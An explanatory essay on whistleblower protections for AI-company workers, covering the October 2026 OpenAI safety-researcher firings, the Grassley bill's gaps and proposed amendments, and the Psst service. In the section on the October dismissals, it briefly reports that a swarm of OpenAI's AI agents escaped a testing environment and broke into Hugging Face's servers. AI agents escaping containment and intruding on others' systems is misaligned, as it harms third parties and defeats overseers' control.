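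Fear has not silenced everyone. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) mentions an open letter of July 2026 in which more than a thousand staff at top AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Signing it may have taken some courage, but a worker can call for a slowdown without revealing confidential information, which makes it much less risky than reporting on a particular model.

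Some workers who raised concerns have lost their jobs, for reasons that remain in dispute. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and her co-authors, two of whom wrote the 2025 report with Gibson, think almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. A former xAI engineer alleges in a California court that the company fired him for repeatedly warning about the safety of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

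### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, a swarm of the company's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI let two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident. Korbak was the technical contact for their investigation.

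OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publish the details, but told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

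The researchers believe that OpenAI used these policies as a pretext. Korbak says the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Psst's co-founder Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) adds Wang's statement that she opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes.

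OpenAI reportedly also checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A company investigating a leak could reasonably find that suspicious, but disappearing messages are also an ordinary privacy setting. Because the messages disappear, neither side has a full record of what the researchers said.

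Both accounts could be partly true. A company can find a real breach of its rules and pursue it harder because the employee has been a nuisance. OpenAI has most of the evidence a court would want in order to weigh the two accounts: what the researchers shared, whether anyone had approved it, and how the company treated other employees who did the same thing.

The researchers might never get to argue about motive, because the law may not protect what they disclosed to outside groups. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. California law protects reports inside the company or to the government, and METR is not part of either. Bullock was writing before the three researchers had given their account, and he withheld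 judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. But their account also describes contact with private groups, so the same problem remains. The law that Gibson and her co-authors proposed in 2025 would not have covered that contact either, since they count anyone outside the company and the government as the public.

The researchers would have a better claim if they had also reported a suspected violation to a manager and that report had contributed to their dismissal. California law would then require OpenAI to prove that it would have fired them anyway. A documented breach of its information rules would be an obvious defence, but a vague allegation of one would be much weaker.

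On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman, calling the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that the lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. In a lawsuit, the researchers could demand records that answer the same questions, but they would first need a legal claim strong enough to reach that stage.

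## What protections Gibson says AI workers need

Gibson describes the protections AI workers need most fully in a list of seven demands at the end of the June 2025 report, which she wrote with four co-authors. Each demand addresses a problem workers face under existing law.

1. **Protect reports of danger and of broken promises.** Wilson and colleagues want the law to cover reports of illegal conduct, of a significant risk to public welfare, and of a company breaking its public commitments on AI safety. Employers could not adopt policies that stop workers from making these reports to a manager or the government. This would protect a worker who has found a danger but no broken law. The commitments matter because AI companies have written many of their safety rules themselves.

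2. **Ban retaliation and make the employer prove its reasons.** Once a worker had shown that they made a protected report, the employer would have to prove that any punishment was unrelated to it. The employer usually holds the evidence about its own motives, as OpenAI does in the dispute over its October dismissals. Workers could also refuse tasks that they reasonably believe are illegal or pose a significant risk to the public. This is broader than the right that aviation workers have, and would suit an industry with few rules.

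3. **Cover more than employees.** The law would protect the outside contractors who test and audit AI systems, as well as subcontractors, unpaid advisers, board members and interns. It would also protect anyone who helps a whistleblower, for example by finding them a lawyer. Psst, where Gibson and her co-author Kristin Brown worked, does exactly that.

4. **Void contracts that forbid protected reports.** This covers NDAs and agreements to take any future dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A worker could not sign these rights away.

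5. **Let oversight bodies see trade secrets.** The existing federal immunity covers only suspected violations of law. Wilson and colleagues would extend it to significant public risks, while keeping the ban on public disclosure.

6. **Let stalled cases move to federal court.** If the Department of Labor had not decided a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the worker could take it to a judge and jury.

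7. **Tell workers their rights.** Companies would have to explain the protections in a way that workers understand, since people who don't know about a protection are less likely to speak.

### The lessons from Boeing

The sixth demand addresses delays like John Barnett's nearly four-year wait in his case against Boeing. Under a 180-day rule, he could have gone to court after about six months. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* adds that a jury lets whistleblowers present their case to members of the community, not just a single judge.

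Courts can be slow too. More than a year after suing Meta, Baig was still fighting the company's motions to dismiss. The right to leave a stalled agency process is still valuable, but it doesn't guarantee a quick result, and a worker without a salary may not be able to wait for an agency or a court.

Wilson and colleagues also think Boeing would have found it harder to dismiss employees' concerns if they had raised them as a group. Ten more employees went public after the whistleblower Joshua Dean died. Each had seen hazards, but none could describe the whole problem because they hadn't known about each other. None of the seven demands would help workers find each other, which is the problem Gibson founded Psst to address.

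### What Grassley's bill adopts and omits

Senator Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Wilson and colleagues urged Congress to pass it, but it meets only some of their demands.

| Demand | In the bill? |
|---|---|
| Reports of danger | Yes, if the company failed "to appropriately respond" |
| Reports of broken public commitments | No |
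| Ban on retaliation | Yes |
| Burden of proof on the employer | Mostly |
| Right to refuse dangerous work | No |
| Cover for people who are not employees | Independent contractors only |
| Cover for helpers | Only for assisting official investigations and proceedings |
| NDAs and arbitration clauses void against protected reports | Yes |
| Trade secrets open to oversight bodies | No |
| Federal court after 180 days | Yes, with a jury |
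| Notice of rights | No |

The bill also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, which was not among the seven demands.

Others have also criticized the omission of public commitments. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, wants the bill to cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. Her example is the employees who complained that OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. SB 53 has since made some of these commitments legal duties, but only under California law, and the federal bill covers only violations of federal law. A worker who reported that a lab had broken its published framework would therefore also need to show a danger.

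The bill borrows its burden-of-proof rules from those for aviation whistleblowers. As under California's § 1102.5, the burden shifts to the employer once the worker shows that the report contributed to the punishment. Wilson and colleagues wanted it to shift earlier, as soon as the worker had shown that they made a protected report. The bill applies the aviation rules only to complaints to the Department of Labor and doesn't mention the burden of proof in court.

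The bill may unintentionally give workers only 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, the deadline in the aviation rules it borrows. Supporters of the bill describe a time limit of at least three years, but that limit applies to lawsuits, and a worker can sue only after complaining to the department. Unless Congress clarifies the deadline, someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer might lose the right to sue.

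Leaving out trade secrets could also weaken the protection. The bill forbids retaliation only for a "lawful act". If a worker gave the government a trade secret to prove a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful. A court might reject that argument, but the fifth demand would largely remove the problem.

### The amendments that Gibson's former co-authors want

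Two of Gibson's 2025 co-authors, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, have since proposed changes to the bill. Their changes overlap with the 2025 demands but are not Gibson's own. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues identified three gaps.

First, the bill voids an NDA only after someone has spoken, so it does nothing for a worker who reads the contract, believes it and stays quiet. Sayidali and her co-authors cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when no court would enforce them. They want to copy the SEC's rule against obstructing reports, which can penalise a company for imposing a silencing agreement even if it never silenced anyone. One such case ended in an $18 million penalty.

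The second gap is that the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, which excludes academics and volunteers who test models for free. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that this definition also leaves out the staff of outside evaluation groups, who are employed by the group and not the lab. They propose covering anyone a lab has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

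Their third concern is equity. The bill offers double back pay, but a court might not count shares that had not yet vested. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. A remedy based on salary alone would miss that half. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to state that taking back equity is retaliation. They also worry that staff at private companies can often sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's stock market listing should eventually ease that problem for its staff, but people who lose their jobs can still lose unvested shares.

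Gitau and colleagues would go further and fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They would also count withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship because of a report as retaliation, since workers on visas may lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job.

### Where the federal bills stand

In June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no action on Grassley's bill since 15 May 2025, when he introduced it and the Senate referred it to committee. Only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the best chance of a vote. The original bill appears to be still pending in December 2026.

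Members of Congress have also proposed three larger bills on advanced AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares how the three would evaluate and block dangerous models, but it doesn't mention whistleblowers, so it leaves open whether the bills would protect them.

Even without a whistleblower clause, these bills could help some workers. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, so a worker could report a breach as a violation of federal law. California's general statute would protect that report. A worker in a state with weaker laws would still need a federal ban on retaliation. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to take effect.

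An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, does include whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But the law firm warns that the draft could also override several state laws on AI developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it the best federal framework for advanced AI safety proposed by that time, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because of this override. Workers in California might gain a federal protection but lose some of the state rules whose violations they can now report.

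### How serious a danger must be

SB 53 protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only if the danger meets the statute's definition of a catastrophic risk. The best argument for a high threshold is that labs constantly find minor hazards. With a lower threshold, almost any disagreement about a product could become a whistleblower case, and companies might respond by letting fewer employees see test results.

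A worker can rarely estimate how many people an unreleased model might hurt. Grassley's bill instead sets the threshold at a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have worked under this standard for decades, and courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe. The standard is therefore less vague than it sounds, and it would cover many harms too small for SB 53.

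The bill also requires that the company failed "to appropriately respond". This requirement is more doubtful, though it has a reasonable purpose, since a lab that finds a danger and fixes it has done nothing wrong. Gitau and colleagues object that workers would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that companies could cite any token measure as a defence. They overstate the first problem, because the bill protects a worker who reasonably believes the response was inadequate, even if the worker is wrong.

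But under this requirement, the bill might not protect early warnings, which are the most useful kind. If an engineer tells a manager about a danger the same day they discover it, the company has not yet failed to respond. Removing the requirement, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would solve this problem.

### How far to protect honest mistakes

Wilson and colleagues want courts to interpret "reasonable belief" broadly, so that a worker who raises a false alarm in good faith keeps their job. They accept that some reports will be wrong. Companies can fairly reply that a false alarm may delay a product and damage colleagues' reputations, and that a worker should check the facts before going to the government.

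How much a worker can check depends on what the company lets them see. Researchers also disagree about which test results are alarming, so even a careful worker can be wrong. If the law protected only correct warnings, workers whose warnings were correct would also hesitate, because they could not be certain in advance. The case for protecting mistaken reports is strongest when they are private, since officials can then dismiss a false alarm without much harm to the company. Even so, the bill's reasonable-belief test would not protect someone who accused an employer without any real basis.

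### Who should receive the reports

Wilson and colleagues also believe that good whistleblower protections encourage companies to fix problems internally, before they become public scandals. Some people would go further and improve internal channels first, because a manager may be able to stop a release the same day, colleagues understand the technology, and dangerous details stay inside the company. But these channels work only if the company wants to hear bad news. A company that has already decided to accept a risk may treat the report as a nuisance, so workers also need somewhere else to report. Grassley's bill protects internal reports without requiring workers to make them first.

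The bill lets workers report outside the company to regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress, but it doesn't create a dedicated office to receive reports. A single office could hire technical experts, store secrets securely and give workers one obvious place to go. But workers would need an alternative if it were slow or politically unwilling to act, so the best arrangement is probably a specialist office that workers could choose to use. The three larger AI bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could take on this role.

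Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, made public warnings in September and October 2026. Neither the 2025 demands nor Grassley's bill would protect public warnings. The bill covers former workers, so someone in Coxon's position could be protected from blacklisting for privately telling a senator about a specific danger, but not for telling a reporter the same thing. A general warning about where AI is heading might not be protected even if made privately, because the bill requires the danger to be specific.

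Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosures when the worker has already reported the problem and nobody has acted within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. They acknowledge that this would be new in the United States. Their best argument is that official channels can fail, and a worker who has tried them all should not have to choose between staying silent and losing all protection.

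The best argument against protecting public disclosures is that nobody can take them back. Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information, but a lab's notes on how a model helps someone make a pathogen may not be classified. A safer rule would protect a worker who publicly says that a danger exists and that officials have ignored it, but not one who publishes the technical details.

### What Psst offers in the meantime

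Psst tries to help people before they decide whether to become whistleblowers. A worker can describe a concern in an encrypted online deposit. Psst's lawyers can read it, advise the worker and look for similar deposits from others. If they find a match, the workers no longer have to decide alone.

In its first year, Psst received roughly 100 requests for help and 55 deposits, and made at least one match. That is modest for a service open to workers across the technology industry and government. Matching works only if at least two people with the same concern use the service, which is unlikely until many more people know about it. Workers without a match can still get legal advice, which may be the more useful part of the service for now.

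Workers also have to trust Psst's lawyers, who hold the key that decrypts the deposits. The encryption doesn't protect a worker if someone steals the key or a lawyer makes a mistake. Workers have to rely on legal privilege too, which may keep a court from ordering the lawyers to hand over what they know.

A deposit doesn't protect anyone from retaliation either. Psst is neither the employer nor the government, so telling Psst about a danger would not count as a protected disclosure under SB 53 or Grassley's bill. An employer that found out might treat the deposit as a breach of confidentiality. If matched workers later go to a regulator together, a company may find it harder to punish them all quietly, but each has only the legal protection they would have had alone.
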